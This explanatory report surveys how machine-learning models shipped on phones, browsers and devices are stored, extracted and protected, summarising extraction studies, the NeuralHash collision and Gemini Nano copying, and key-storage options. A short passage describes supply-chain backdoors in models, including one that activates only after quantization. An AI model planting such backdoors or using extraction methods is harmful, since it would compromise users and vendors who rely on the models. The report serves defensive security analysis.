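# Protecting Machine Learning Models Stored on Users' Devices

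## What is stored on the device, and who might attack it?

On-device machine learning means running a trained model on the user's own phone, laptop, browser, car or microcontroller instead of on a company's servers. Developers choose it because the user's data can stay on the device, answers arrive without a network delay, and the feature works offline. However, the developer has to put the model on the device. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model computes, and the device must hold them to run it. Anyone who can read them there has white-box access, which means having the model's weights and structure rather than only being able to send it inputs and see the outputs. An attacker could also change what the model does if they can overwrite the weights.

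### The files and where they sit

Developers ship other files and code along with a model's weights. *SoK*, a survey of mobile security research (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), includes in its list of a deployed model's contents the structure, the weights, the shapes of the inputs and outputs, and helper files such as labels, vocabularies and tokenizers (which cut text into the units a language model reads). Many products add adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a general model for one task. Ordinary code around the model resizes an image before the model runs or turns scores into a decision afterwards.

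The small settings files stored with a model also matter to an attacker. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined the models inside Apple's operating systems and found that the American English text-message filter keeps its decision threshold in a separate settings file. The filter treats a message as promotional only if it scores at least 0.85. An attacker able to rewrite that number could change how the filter classifies messages without altering the model's weights.

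| Place | What it usually holds | Who can ordinarily reach it |
|---|---|---|
| App package | Models that ship with an app, labels, processing code | Anyone who obtains the app can unpack it |
| App data folder | Models that an app or browser fetches later, adapters, caches | On a phone, the app itself; on a desktop computer, often any program the user runs |
| System partition | Models that belong to the operating system | Some files are open to apps for reading; only system updates should write |
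| Microcontroller flash | Program and weights together in one image | The device's own program, and anyone with a working debug connection |
| DRAM (main working memory) | Loaded weights, decrypted copies, intermediate results | The program that runs the model, and the operating system's core |
| Accelerator memory | Weights and intermediate results during computation | The same program, through the accelerator's driver |

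One vendor may use several of these places at once. Apple seals some models into a signed, read-only system volume, which changes only when the operating system is updated, and delivers others on demand to storage outside that volume, as Agyemang and colleagues describe. Google's Chrome keeps its language model in the browser's own folder. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding it there on a Mac, in a directory that the system only hides from view. The last two rows of the table often describe the same memory, because phone accelerators generally share DRAM with the main processor, while a separate graphics card in a desktop computer has its own memory.

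A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits each, 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, reduces accuracy somewhat, but developers accept the loss because phones have little memory. Apple (2025) compressed its language model of about three billion weights to 2 bits per weight, with 4 bits for the table that represents words, so it takes somewhat more than 0.75 GB. The third generation of Apple's models adds one with 20 billion weights for the company's most capable devices. Apple does not state the bit width, but at 2 bits per weight the model would take 5 GB.

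Chrome's model takes about 4 GB once installed, and Google asks for about 20 GB of free space before the download (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*). Four gigabytes can hold four billion weights at 8 bits each, or two billion at 16. The most aggressive compression uses roughly one bit per weight, which shrinks the 27-billion-weight model described in The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB. By contrast, one of the Apple models that Agyemang and colleagues studied has a weights file of 208 bytes.

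None of these sizes would delay a thief for long, and quantized weights are as easy to read as full-precision ones. Size is a problem mainly for the defender, because any protected area has to come out of the limited memory available to an app. The Decoder reports that a phone with 12 GB of memory leaves about 6 GB for a single app. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026) is more cautious and counts on about 2 GB from a phone with 8 GB.

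### Cryptographic and hardware terms

Attempts to protect these files rely on a few standard tools. One is the cryptographic hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A device that keeps the correct fingerprint in a safe place can detect an altered model, but the hash does not hide the model's contents.

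The developer computes a digital signature from the file's hash with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature, even far from the developer. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly the bytes in the file.

Symmetric encryption keeps a file secret by scrambling it with a key, and only the same key can restore it. A device that has to run the model offline must hold that key or the means to derive it, so an attacker who cannot break the encryption will look for the key instead.

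All these checks depend on a root of trust, which is a key or piece of code that the manufacturer fixes in hardware. It verifies the first program to run at start-up, which verifies the operating system, which verifies apps and data. An attacker who defeats one check can forge the results of every later one.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that should stay secure even if an attacker takes over the ordinary operating system. The usual example on phones is TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm. Many TEEs can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software or data the hardware has loaded. Isolation does not imply encryption. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that TrustZone leaves the contents of DRAM unencrypted.

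DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. Rapid, repeated access to some rows of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This fault, called Rowhammer, can let a program change memory that it has no permission to write. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits to detect and repair a limited number of flips. Common designs repair one flipped bit in each memory word and detect two, but three or more can go undetected.

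### The life of a model

Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome downloads, updates and deletes its language model, Gemini Nano. The download normally begins when a web page first calls one of the browser's built-in AI functions. Chrome runs a short test program to estimate the graphics processor's speed, then downloads a larger variant (such as one with four billion weights) or a smaller one (such as one with two billion). It also downloads an adapter if the function needs one. Each update is a complete new model, which Chrome downloads while the old one keeps working, so the disk can temporarily hold two full models. Chrome deletes the model when free space runs low, but the adapters can remain for another 30 days.

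The table below lists the same stages and shows at which ones a readable copy of the model exists, for developers who ship a plain file and for those who encrypt it.

| Stage | Plain model file | Encrypted model file |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Readable on the server and on arrival | No readable copy on the device |
| Storage | Readable | No readable copy, if the key is safe |
| Decryption | Does not apply | Readable copy appears in working memory, or in a temporary file |
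| Loading | Readable in working memory | Readable in working memory |
| Compilation for the accelerator | Readable in working memory, and often in a cache in storage | The same, unless the software encrypts the cache as well |
| Inference | Readable in DRAM and accelerator memory | The same, unless a TEE shields it |
| Unloading | Stored file stays; remnants may survive in freed memory | Remnants may survive in freed memory, swap files and caches |

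Encryption protects a model while it is stored, but the model must be decrypted before the processor can use it. Huang and colleagues describe how researchers have exploited this by modifying an app to reveal which memory region receives the decrypted model, and then copying that region.

Compiled models are an easily overlooked place where weights may be stored. Phones use many different processors, so Apple's and Google's mobile frameworks, Core ML and LiteRT, compile models on the device for its particular chip. *Separate Concerns* reports that this can take over a minute for large models, which is a strong reason to cache the result. The cache may contain the weights in a rearranged form. Some of Apple's bundles already include precompiled pieces for particular devices. Rearranging the weights gives limited protection, because tools such as *NeuroDeX* (2025) can reconstruct models from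 compiled programs.

The contents of working memory can also end up in storage. When memory runs short, a desktop operating system writes idle regions to a swap file on disk and reads them back later. It can drop unchanged pages of an ordinary model file because the original is still on disk, but a decrypted copy exists only in memory, so the system has to save it. An encrypted model may therefore reach the disk in readable form. Hibernation, which saves working memory to disk before power-off, has the same effect. The exposure varies by platform, since some systems encrypt their swap files, and Android phones commonly compress idle memory within DRAM instead of writing it to flash.

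Apple's 20-billion-weight model is stored in full in flash, and the software loads selected blocks of weights into DRAM for each request, with 1 to 4 billion weights active at a time. A single snapshot of working memory would therefore miss most of the model, but the file in flash contains all of it.

### Five attackers

An attacker can benefit from copying a model in three ways. They get a product without paying to train it. White-box access helps them craft slightly altered images or messages that the model misclassifies. The copy may also reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record.

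The second gain has been measured most clearly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers converted mobile models back into a form that lets an attacker calculate which changes to an input will mislead the model. Attacks with this access succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% without it. The attacker still has to get the deceptive input to the model, which Huang and colleagues consider a weak point of such attacks because users normally control what their phone's camera or microphone picks up. This objection is weaker for a spam filter, which is meant to process messages from strangers.

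What an attacker can gain depends on what the attacker controls, and five positions cover most of the cases in this field.

The device's owner can install the app, attach debugging tools and take unlimited time, and can often remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Owners are in the most practical position to steal a model because they don't need access to anyone else's device. They also learn about other people's devices from their own, because vendors send the same files to everyone. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 iPadOS models in one format with their iPhone counterparts and found that all were byte-for-byte identical. An owner might also alter the model to disable a licence check or a content filter, which harms other users only if the owner passes the altered version on.

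Another app on the same device has much less access. Phone operating systems confine each app to its own files, although an app can send inputs to some system models and read some of their files. It may also learn about a model through shared hardware. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that infers a model's structure from the timing of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Knowing the structure made later attempts to copy the model up to 5.8 times as effective as attempts made without it. Rowhammer matters here because it may let an app alter another program's model without permission. Desktop computers often confine programs less strictly, so a program running under the user's account may be able to read the browser's model file directly.

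Malware with kernel privileges controls the core of the operating system and can read any file or memory outside a TEE. An attacker could usually steal a standard model more easily from their own phone, but the victim's copy is worth stealing if it differs from everyone else's, as it may when the device retrains the model on its user's behaviour. Altering the model is more useful to the attacker, who could make a scam detector miss scams or steer suggestions while the device appears to work normally. However, Agyemang and colleagues note that on an unmodified Apple device, an attacker who controls the running system must also control the start-up process to rewrite the sealed volume.

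Someone with physical access to the device, such as a thief, a repairer or a competitor's laboratory, can reach its chips even without the passcode. This attacker can read a flash chip directly, use a debug connection that the manufacturer left open, or chill the DRAM so that its contents survive a restart. A model copied this way is most valuable when it isn't available in a downloadable app, as with a camera or an industrial sensor. To alter the model, the attacker can rewrite the flash or disturb the power supply during a security check. Each change affects only one device, but a key extracted from one device can expose many if the manufacturer reused it.

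An attacker in the delivery chain handles the model before it reaches the device. This could be whoever runs a conversion tool, a public model repository, a download server or an unofficial app store. They may get the model before its developer encrypts it, which makes it easy to copy, but their distinctive advantage is that one change to the model reaches every user. That change can be a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that is inactive in the full-precision model and becomes active when the developer quantizes the model to 8 bits. A signature added after quantization would certify the tampered file.

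### Copying without reading the file

All five attackers can also try to imitate a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights. They can send the model many inputs, record its answers and train a substitute on the pairs. The substitute can be good enough for some purposes. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that in one test on ten real apps, deceptive inputs built with such substitutes succeeded 66.60% of the time on average.

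Storage protection cannot prevent this, because a useful model has to answer queries. *Amulet* (2025), which uses a TEE to shield a model on the user's device, therefore excludes such attacks from its goal, which is to ensure that an attacker learns no more than queries alone would allow. Encryption, trusted hardware and disguise can offer no more than this, so the defences in the following sections are best judged against that standard.

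### Where the research has gone

Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched the Scopus database for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and selected 61 papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. (Their introduction gives 71, but the selection table and the counts by category give 61.) Six of the attack papers are about deceptive inputs, four about model theft, two each about physical attacks, data privacy and tampering, and one about draining the battery. Of the defence papers, 15 describe splitting a model between a TEE and ordinary hardware, 13 improve or extend TEEs themselves, eight are about access control and eight about obfuscation.

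Most of the defences address theft. The review assigns 27 of them to intellectual property and 10 to data privacy, but only three to tampering and three to physical attacks. It lists none against deceptive inputs, the largest attack category. Some of this imbalance probably comes from the search, which required phrases such as "on-device model" or "TinyML" (machine learning on microcontrollers). Rowhammer research often uses other vocabulary, and no Rowhammer paper appears among the 17 attacks, so the count of two attack papers on tampering is almost certainly too low. Only five of the 44 defences, all from 2024 and 2025, address language models, although Apple and Google now place these multi-gigabyte models on users' devices. This shortage is harder to attribute to the search.

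## How easily are models copied from shipped apps and products?

Anyone who can install an app can usually unpack it, and several research groups have downloaded apps in bulk to see how many models they could copy this way. Their best-known percentages measure different things, so they cannot be added together or read as a trend.

### Searching the files and watching the app run

Static search means examining an app's files without running the app. A model is normally a separate file in one of a few common formats, so a program can unpack the app and look for typical file names, the markers that identify each format, and the code libraries that run models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) reports that most models sit in one of two standard resource folders. The search takes seconds per app, needs no phone, and finds models for features the searcher never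 uses.

Static search can usually detect an encrypted model, though not read it, by measuring the file's entropy, which is how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values. If *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, which ranges from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Encrypted data looks random and scores close to 8. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used a threshold of 7.99, while the unencrypted models in its sample from one app store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also score high, so the study excluded them by file type.

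Some apps download their models after installation, so the models are not in the app package. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no model, and inferred that they work this way. Searching the phone's storage after the download can reveal these models. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) used this method to find the image model of a Google service that detects nudity on Android phones, without having to intercept the model at run time.

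In run-time instrumentation, a researcher adds code to an app running on a phone they control and watches the app as it loads, decrypts or discards a model. Extra layers of encryption may not prevent this. Sun and colleagues recovered readable models from a loan app that had encrypted each model, packed them into one archive and then encrypted the archive.

Instrumenting a running app takes much more work than a static search, because someone has to install the app, register, and use the feature that calls the model. Some of the Chinese apps in the study required a local phone number or bank account before the feature would start. If the model doesn't run, it won't appear in memory, so instrumentation can miss files that a static search would have found in seconds.

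### What the 41% and the 66% count

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 new, trending or recently updated Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found on-device models in 1,468 of the apps, and 602 of those (41%) did not encrypt their models. The count of 1,468 is probably too low, because their search tool missed 30 of 219 known machine-learning apps in a test. The 41% figure depends heavily on the mix of stores, because 1,290 of the 1,468 apps came from the Chinese stores, where encryption was more common. On Google Play alone, 74% of the machine-learning apps left their models unencrypted.

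The unprotected share is higher when counted by individual file than by app. Sun and colleagues found that 4,254 of 6,522 models were unprotected, which is 65%, although their paper reports 77%.

The remaining 866 apps used encryption, and the paper's summary puts the share of these that still gave up their models at 66%. Later work such as *NeuroDeX* repeats this figure without the sample size. Combined with the first result, it would mean that an attacker could copy models from about 80% of all the machine-learning apps:

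41% + (66% × 59%) ≈ 80%

However, Sun and colleagues tried run-time extraction on 82 apps, not 866. They got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of these and extracted models from 18, which is 62% of the 29, rather than 66%, and only 22% of the 82. The sample was also not random, because the researchers favoured widely used models when choosing its 59 Chinese apps. The success rate among the 29 apps is therefore weak evidence about the other protected apps.

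Counting the apps that share models gives a better estimate. Many developers buy models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, so the same encrypted file appears in unrelated apps. One model for liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. An attacker who extracts such a model from one app has the model used in all of them. Sun and colleagues calculate that their 18 successful extractions exposed models used by 347 apps. With the 602 unprotected apps, the total is 949 out of 1,468, or about 65%. This is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because a more persistent attacker could presumably have got the feature running in some of the other 53 apps.

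### Later counts on Android

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, repeated the static search on about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 to 2023. They found roughly 16,500 model files, or about 3,000 after removing exact duplicates. Of all the files, 48.81% were readable, compared with 33.83% of the distinct models. These are percentages of models, so they cannot be compared directly with the 41% of apps in the earlier study. Only about half of the 16,500 files were readable, although the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues describes all of them as successfully extracted.

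The gap between the two percentages indicates that readable models are reused more than the others, perhaps because many come with free developer kits that thousands of apps include. The roughly 8,050 readable files contain about 1,015 distinct models, or about eight copies of each, while the other 8,450 or so files contain about 1,985 models, or roughly four copies of each. Some copies may also come from successive versions of the same app.

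Nayan and colleagues also tried the run-time tool from the earlier study. It could handle the formats of only 27 of their distinct encrypted models, and they tested it on ten of these, chosen at random. They recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked instrumentation, others never ran the relevant feature, and the tool had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. These ten failures are weak evidence that run-time attacks often fail outside the laboratory, though Tsiatsikas and colleagues take them as a sign of this. At the 22% success rate that Sun and colleagues achieved, all ten attempts would still fail about 8% of the time. The failures also had more to do with an ageing tool and awkward registration screens than with protections that would stop an attacker who wanted one particular model.

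*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) runs the model inside its own app, so the attacker doesn't have to find it in memory. The study started with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play as of September 2021. An automatic search reduced these to 2,207, and manual checks left 1,511 with working on-device machine learning. The tool analyses an app's code to find the few functions through which the rest of the app calls the model, the order of those calls and the values they take. It then generates a script that makes the same calls on an instrumented phone, with the attacker's own pictures as input. The app itself checks the licence, decrypts the model and prepares the input.

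This worked for 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (82.73%), which *NeuroDeX* describes as the share of models executed. The figure counts apps whose machine-learning feature an outsider could run at will, not necessarily apps whose model weights the attacker obtained. An attacker could still run a paid feature on a rack of phones and sell access to it, or query the model without limit to imitate it. In one trial, Ren and colleagues used up to 24,000 face pictures to train a substitute for an app's smile detector. Deceptive images designed using the substitute fooled the original 11% of the time when the substitute had the smallest training set and 42% when it had the largest.

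The protection developers chose made less difference than one might expect. The tool never has to read the model file, so it succeeded even with 92% of the apps that used a custom file format, compared with 68% of those that had plain models. Encryption had a clearer effect, reducing the tool's success rate to 45%, but only 85 apps used it. Most of the failures the team sampled came from limits of the analysis software, such as an incomplete map of which functions call which.

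Ren and colleagues also found that, of the 15,435 models in their sample, 61% were in plain form, 37% were in custom formats that common software could not open, and 2% were encrypted. Sun and colleagues count only encryption as protection, so by their definition 98% of these models would be unprotected. The choice of definition can therefore change the share of models counted as unprotected more than several years of changes in the app market can.

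### iPhone apps

Researchers began studying iPhone apps later because Apple makes them harder to collect and unpack. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,907 apps gathered up to September 2022 and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them. The researchers had searched for apps likely to contain models, so 334 out of 2,907 overstates how common such apps are. Among the 2,312 top free apps in the sample, 190 (8%) contained models.

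The most common format was Apple's own Core ML, with 37% of the models that the researchers could assign to a framework. They treated Core ML models as partly closed, meaning that an outsider can see the structure but has difficulty extracting the weights. (Apple also offers developers encryption for these models, which is a separate protection.)

However, many apps exist for both iPhone and Android, and the developer may put the same model in each. Hu and colleagues compared the models in 334 pairs of apps. Where the formats differed, they either converted the Android model to Core ML and compared the two, or checked that both models gave exactly the same outputs for the same inputs. They found 332 iPhone models with an identical Android counterpart. For 62 of these, the iPhone app used Core ML and the Android app used TensorFlow Lite, a format whose weights are easy to read. An attacker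 can copy any of those 62 models from the Android app, so a developer who ships the same model in both apps gains little by protecting only one.

| Study | Sample | What the main figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, static search | 1,468 Android apps with models | Apps that do not encrypt their models | 602 (41%) |
| Sun and colleagues, run-time extraction | 82 Android apps, most with encrypted models | Apps that gave up a model | 18 (22%, or 62% of the 29 in which the feature ran) |
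| Nayan and colleagues, static search | About 16,500 model files from 210,000 Android packages | Readable models | 48.81% of all files, 33.83% of distinct models |
| Ren and colleagues, run-time reuse | 1,511 Android apps with models | Apps whose model an outsider could operate | 1,250 (82.73%) |
| Hu and colleagues, static search | 2,907 iPhone apps | Apps in which the search found models | 334, with 1,883 models |

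All of these samples predate 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count since, and recent papers rely on earlier work. *LLMAID* (2025), a study of AI features in Android apps, cites an earlier total of 56,682 AI apps out of 7,259,232. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a way to mark models so that owners can recognise copies, cites previous work for the claim that most on-device models lack protection. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues also draws on the established studies to describe how attackers extract models.

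Models have changed since these data were collected. The iPhone models in the 2022 sample averaged 0.45 MB, and at least 83% were convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. Developers often left small vision models like these readable between about 2020 and 2023, but the counts don't measure how app developers now treat language models thousands of times larger.

### NeuralHash and Gemini Nano

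Two well-known cases involve models built into the operating system or the browser. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with a database of known child sexual abuse images. The comparison relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit code. Unlike a cryptographic hash, NeuralHash is meant to give the same code to a picture and to a resized or recompressed copy of it.

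Released versions of Apple's operating systems already contained the network. About two weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a way to export it to a standard format. Within hours, another researcher, Cory Cornelius, had produced a collision by constructing a grey, noise-like image with the same code as a photograph of a dog. Having the weights made this much easier. The export also showed that Apple's model formats were less closed than the later iPhone study assumed.

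Apple replied that the exported network was a generic version, not the final one intended for iCloud Photos. It also said that a second, secret algorithm on its servers would recheck the pictures once an account reached 30 matches, before any human reviewer saw them. An attacker who had only the exported network could not test an image against that second algorithm. Apple said it had included NeuralHash in the operating system so researchers could inspect it. In December 2022 it abandoned the plan, which had drawn much broader objections about privacy and surveillance.

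The reply was reasonable for a system with a second check on a server, since its safety did not depend on keeping the phone's model secret. A filter that runs entirely on the device has no second check. If its weights become public, an attacker can test images on an exact copy until one gets through.

Copying Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, took less technical work. In 2024 users copied its weights out of test versions of Chrome and posted them online, where others converted the model to run outside the browser. Chrome still delivered the model as a file of about 4 GB in 2026. Google may have judged that the copies did it little harm, or it may have had no practical way to hide a model this large on ordinary desktop computers.

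### When does an exposed model amount to a loss?

Huang and colleagues caution that access to a model is not enough by itself to attack the whole system. Similarly, theft of a readable model file harms its owner only if the file contains something that others can use and could not easily get elsewhere.

Many app models started from public ones. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 60% of the models in commercial apps have a structure comparable to a pre-trained model from TensorFlow Hub, a public collection. The comparison finds the longest sequence of layers that occurs in both models in the same order. If this sequence has *L* layers and the models have *n*₁ and *n*₂ layers, the similarity is 2*L* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂). For example, a 100-layer app model and an 80-layer public model with a shared sequence of 72 layers score 144/180, or 0.8, the threshold Hu and colleagues use.

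A model can count toward that 60% without being public. Structure is the easy part of a model to reproduce, and a company can train a public design on years of private data. The resulting model would count as similar even though its weights were not available anywhere else. To identify such models, researchers also check how many of the matching layers have the same weights. If every layer has the same weights, the model has nothing left to steal. If only the last few layers differ, the model is a light adaptation, and those layers contain whatever the developer added. None of the large counts of exposed models includes how many fall into each group, and an estimate of loss would require that number.

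Building on a public model can also leave an app open to deceptive inputs. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identifies which public model a developer adapted and builds a close imitation from it. Deceptive inputs made with such imitations succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. In the iPhone study, Hu and colleagues attacked ten Core ML models without extracting their weights, with an average success rate of 75%. Hiding the final weights would not have prevented attacks of this kind.

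Whether a thief can use a copied model is less certain. Nayan and colleagues point out that the file may not reveal what the model is for, how to prepare its input, or what its output numbers mean. A face model, for example, may work only if the image is cropped, rotated and scaled in a particular way. But these problems seem to hinder thieves more than stop them. Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained models an attacker could use directly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that a conversion tool worked on 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models from real apps, and Huang and colleagues describe another tool that reconstructs the code for preparing inputs and reading outputs. Ren and colleagues' method avoids the problem because the app itself prepares the inputs and reads the outputs.

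Estimates of the money at stake need similar care. Sun and colleagues estimate that a thief could save $772,040 in development costs. Of this, $725,000 is a year's pay for five engineers, and most of the rest is storage and computing. That total might be reasonable for a specialist supplier that trains a face-recognition model from scratch, but it is far too high for a developer who spent a few days adapting a public image classifier. The evidence on model structure suggests that many app models were adapted from public ones.

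Licence prices are a firmer guide to the value of models that companies sell. Sun and colleagues cite annual fees of $50,000 to $200,000 for an offline licence from the supplier Face++. They also found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. This is the closest evidence of real misuse in these studies, although some of the sharing may have been legitimate. Reusing a licence didn't require extracting the model, because developers had shipped the licence file unprotected next to the model and copying that file was enough.

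When a vendor also publishes a similar model, keeping the shipped model secret protects only what differs between them. Google gives away the weights of its Gemma family, which includes versions for phones, and said in 2025 that its open Gemma 3n model shared an architecture with the next generation of Gemini Nano. A competitor who wants a small language model can therefore download a documented one from Google with a licence to use it. Copying Gemini Nano from Chrome instead would add legal risk and perhaps a modest gain in quality. The copy might be more useful to someone looking for inputs that make Chrome's own features misbehave, because a similar model works less well for that purpose than the exact one.

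Sun and colleagues found liveness detection models in 872 apps, 59% of the machine-learning apps in their sample, and more than 100 apps used on-device models for banking and loans. A supplier that sells the same liveness detection model to dozens of apps loses licence income if a copy circulates. A fraudster can also practise against the copy in private before trying to pass an app's identity check.

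## Does encrypting the stored model keep it secret?

Encrypting a model before shipping it defeats a static search, but the phone still needs the key to run the model. Encryption works for messages because the sender and recipient share a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the person trying to steal a shipped model may be the user whose phone decrypts it.

A thief who uses run-time instrumentation can copy the model once the app has decrypted it, so the choice of cipher makes little difference. Guyomard and colleagues point out that most inference engines, the libraries that carry out a model's calculations, are open source, which makes it relatively easy to find the function that loads the model. The protection therefore depends on who can get the key and who can access the model as it loads.

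### Four places to keep the key

The simplest option is to write the key into the app's code. Every customer then receives the key along with the model, and only one of them has to find it. Splitting the key into pieces or calculating it when the app runs slows the search, but the code still contains everything needed to rebuild the key.

Fetching the key from a server keeps it out of the app package. The server can refuse requests from unlicensed accounts or withdrawn versions of the app, and it can ask for an attestation that the phone is running genuine software. Without an attestation, the server can't easily tell the real app from a modified copy. Once the key arrives, it is in the app's memory, and an app that has to work offline must also store it on the device.

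A system keystore creates keys and uses them on an app's behalf. The app sends data to the keystore and gets back the encrypted or decrypted result. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) explains that Android's keystore normally does this inside the TEE. On some phones it can instead use a secure element, a separate tamper-resistant chip with its own processor and memory. The key never enters ordinary memory, so even malware with kernel privileges cannot copy it unless it also breaks the protected hardware. If the phone has no such hardware, Android falls back on a software keystore without raising an error.

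However, malware with these privileges can still make the keystore use the key. Blessing and colleagues note that it can then decrypt only data on the device, which limits the harm if the most sensitive data is on a server. This does little to protect a model, because the whole model is on the device and the attacker needs to decrypt it only once. The keystore can also require a fingerprint or passcode before each use. That would hinder malware, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the device and can supply either one.

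Protected hardware is also slow. On a Pixel 8 phone, Blessing and colleagues took 0.02 seconds to encrypt 1 MiB (about 1 MB) with a software key, 0.42 seconds in the TEE and 15.43 seconds in the secure element. (Their introduction gives about 3 seconds for the secure element, but their detailed measurements support the higher figure.) The time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so if decryption takes as long as encryption, a 4 GB language model would take about 27 minutes to decrypt in the TEE and more than 16 hours in the secure element. The TEE of a Samsung Galaxy S24 was about seven times as fast, but would still need about four minutes.

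Developers can avoid the delay by encrypting the model with an ordinary software key and using the keystore only to encrypt that key. The key is 256 bits long, so the hardware can process it in about a hundredth of a second. But the app then needs the decrypted key in its own memory to decrypt the model, so anyone who can read that memory can copy the key.

The fourth option binds the key to one chip, so a copied model file is useless on any other device. *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (Bang and Lee, December 2025) presents a prototype that uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component for storing keys. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, with the TPM running as a program inside the board's TEE. It encrypted only the most important layers of an image classifier and removed the readable versions from the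 model file. Without the right TPM, software cannot decrypt those layers, and the model gives no valid output.

With two protected layers, loading the model for the first time took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and running it afterwards was no slower. Setting up the TPM alone took 31.6 milliseconds, which is more than the 27-millisecond increase, so the timings do not quite add up, but the added delay was clearly small. Bang and Lee acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the running system can still see the decrypted layers while they are briefly in memory. Such an attacker could copy them and rebuild a model that runs anywhere.

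The table shows which of the five attackers each option stops from reading the model.

| Where the key is | Device's owner | Another app | Kernel malware | Physical access | Delivery chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the app's code | No | No | No | No | No |
| On a server | No, but needs a run-time attack | Yes, on phones | No, once the app has the key | Yes, if the device never stores the key | Yes, after encryption |
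| In a hardware keystore | No, though the stored key stays secret | Yes, on phones | No, though the stored key stays secret | Yes, unless the attacker breaks the hardware or gets the device unlocked | Yes, if the key travels separately |
| Bound to one chip | No, but the encrypted file works on one device only | Yes, on phones | No, for the same reason as the owner | Yes, unless the attacker breaks the hardware or gets the device unlocked | Yes, after encryption |

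Device owners are best placed to copy a model, so the owner's column matters most for theft. None of the options protects the model if someone in the delivery chain gets it before the developer encrypts it.

### How Apple encrypts app models

Apple introduced encryption for Core ML models in 2020. Katti and Durant (2020) explained the process in *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, a talk at the company's developer conference. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server generates the key, keeps it and sends a copy to the developer, who can share it with their team. When the developer builds the app, Xcode compiles the model and encrypts the compiled version.

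Customers receive the app without the key. The first time the app loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely. Core ML then decrypts the model into working memory, while the stored file stays encrypted. According to Katti and Durant, the phone never needs to fetch that key again. Apple's current documentation page *Encrypting a Model in Your App* still tells developers to encrypt the model as they compile the app.

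Every customer's copy of a model normally uses the same key, so a leak of that key from the developer's files would expose every copy. The app also has to contact Apple's server at least once to get the key. The accepted answer to a question on Apple's developer forum, *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, suggests loading the model when the user first opens the app, because the phone doesn't fetch the key during installation.

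In another forum discussion, *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, two development teams reported that encrypted models in their released apps had suddenly stopped loading because the phones could not fetch the keys. The models loaded normally again the next day, and one developer suspected an outage at Apple. That developer's team said the failure had affected all its users. If so, phones must sometimes fetch a key again after using it, contrary to Apple's description in 2020.

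Encrypted models do not work on every Apple computer. In *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, a developer reports that an encrypted model loaded on two Macs with Apple processors but not on a 2019 Mac with an Intel processor. Unencrypted, the same model loaded on the Intel Mac. A developer who still supports Intel Macs may have to ship an unencrypted copy, which would undo the protection for everyone.

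Apple leaves many of its own models readable. Agyemang and colleagues found weights in plain form in 368 of the 1,137 model files and bundles they collected from Apple's operating systems. They recognised no encryption in any of the weight formats they examined. Some of the other 769 items may also be readable, because the automatic scan could not interpret some of their formats.

### Using a model without having the key

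Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, tried to get past Core ML's encryption in an iPhone app. He found that Apple uses AES, the standard symmetric cipher, with a 128-bit key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, downloads the key and decrypts the model. He identified some of the information in the phone's request for a key, including the model's name and the developer's team. But Apple had disguised the code that builds the request so heavily that he could not extract the key, and he did not decrypt the stored file.

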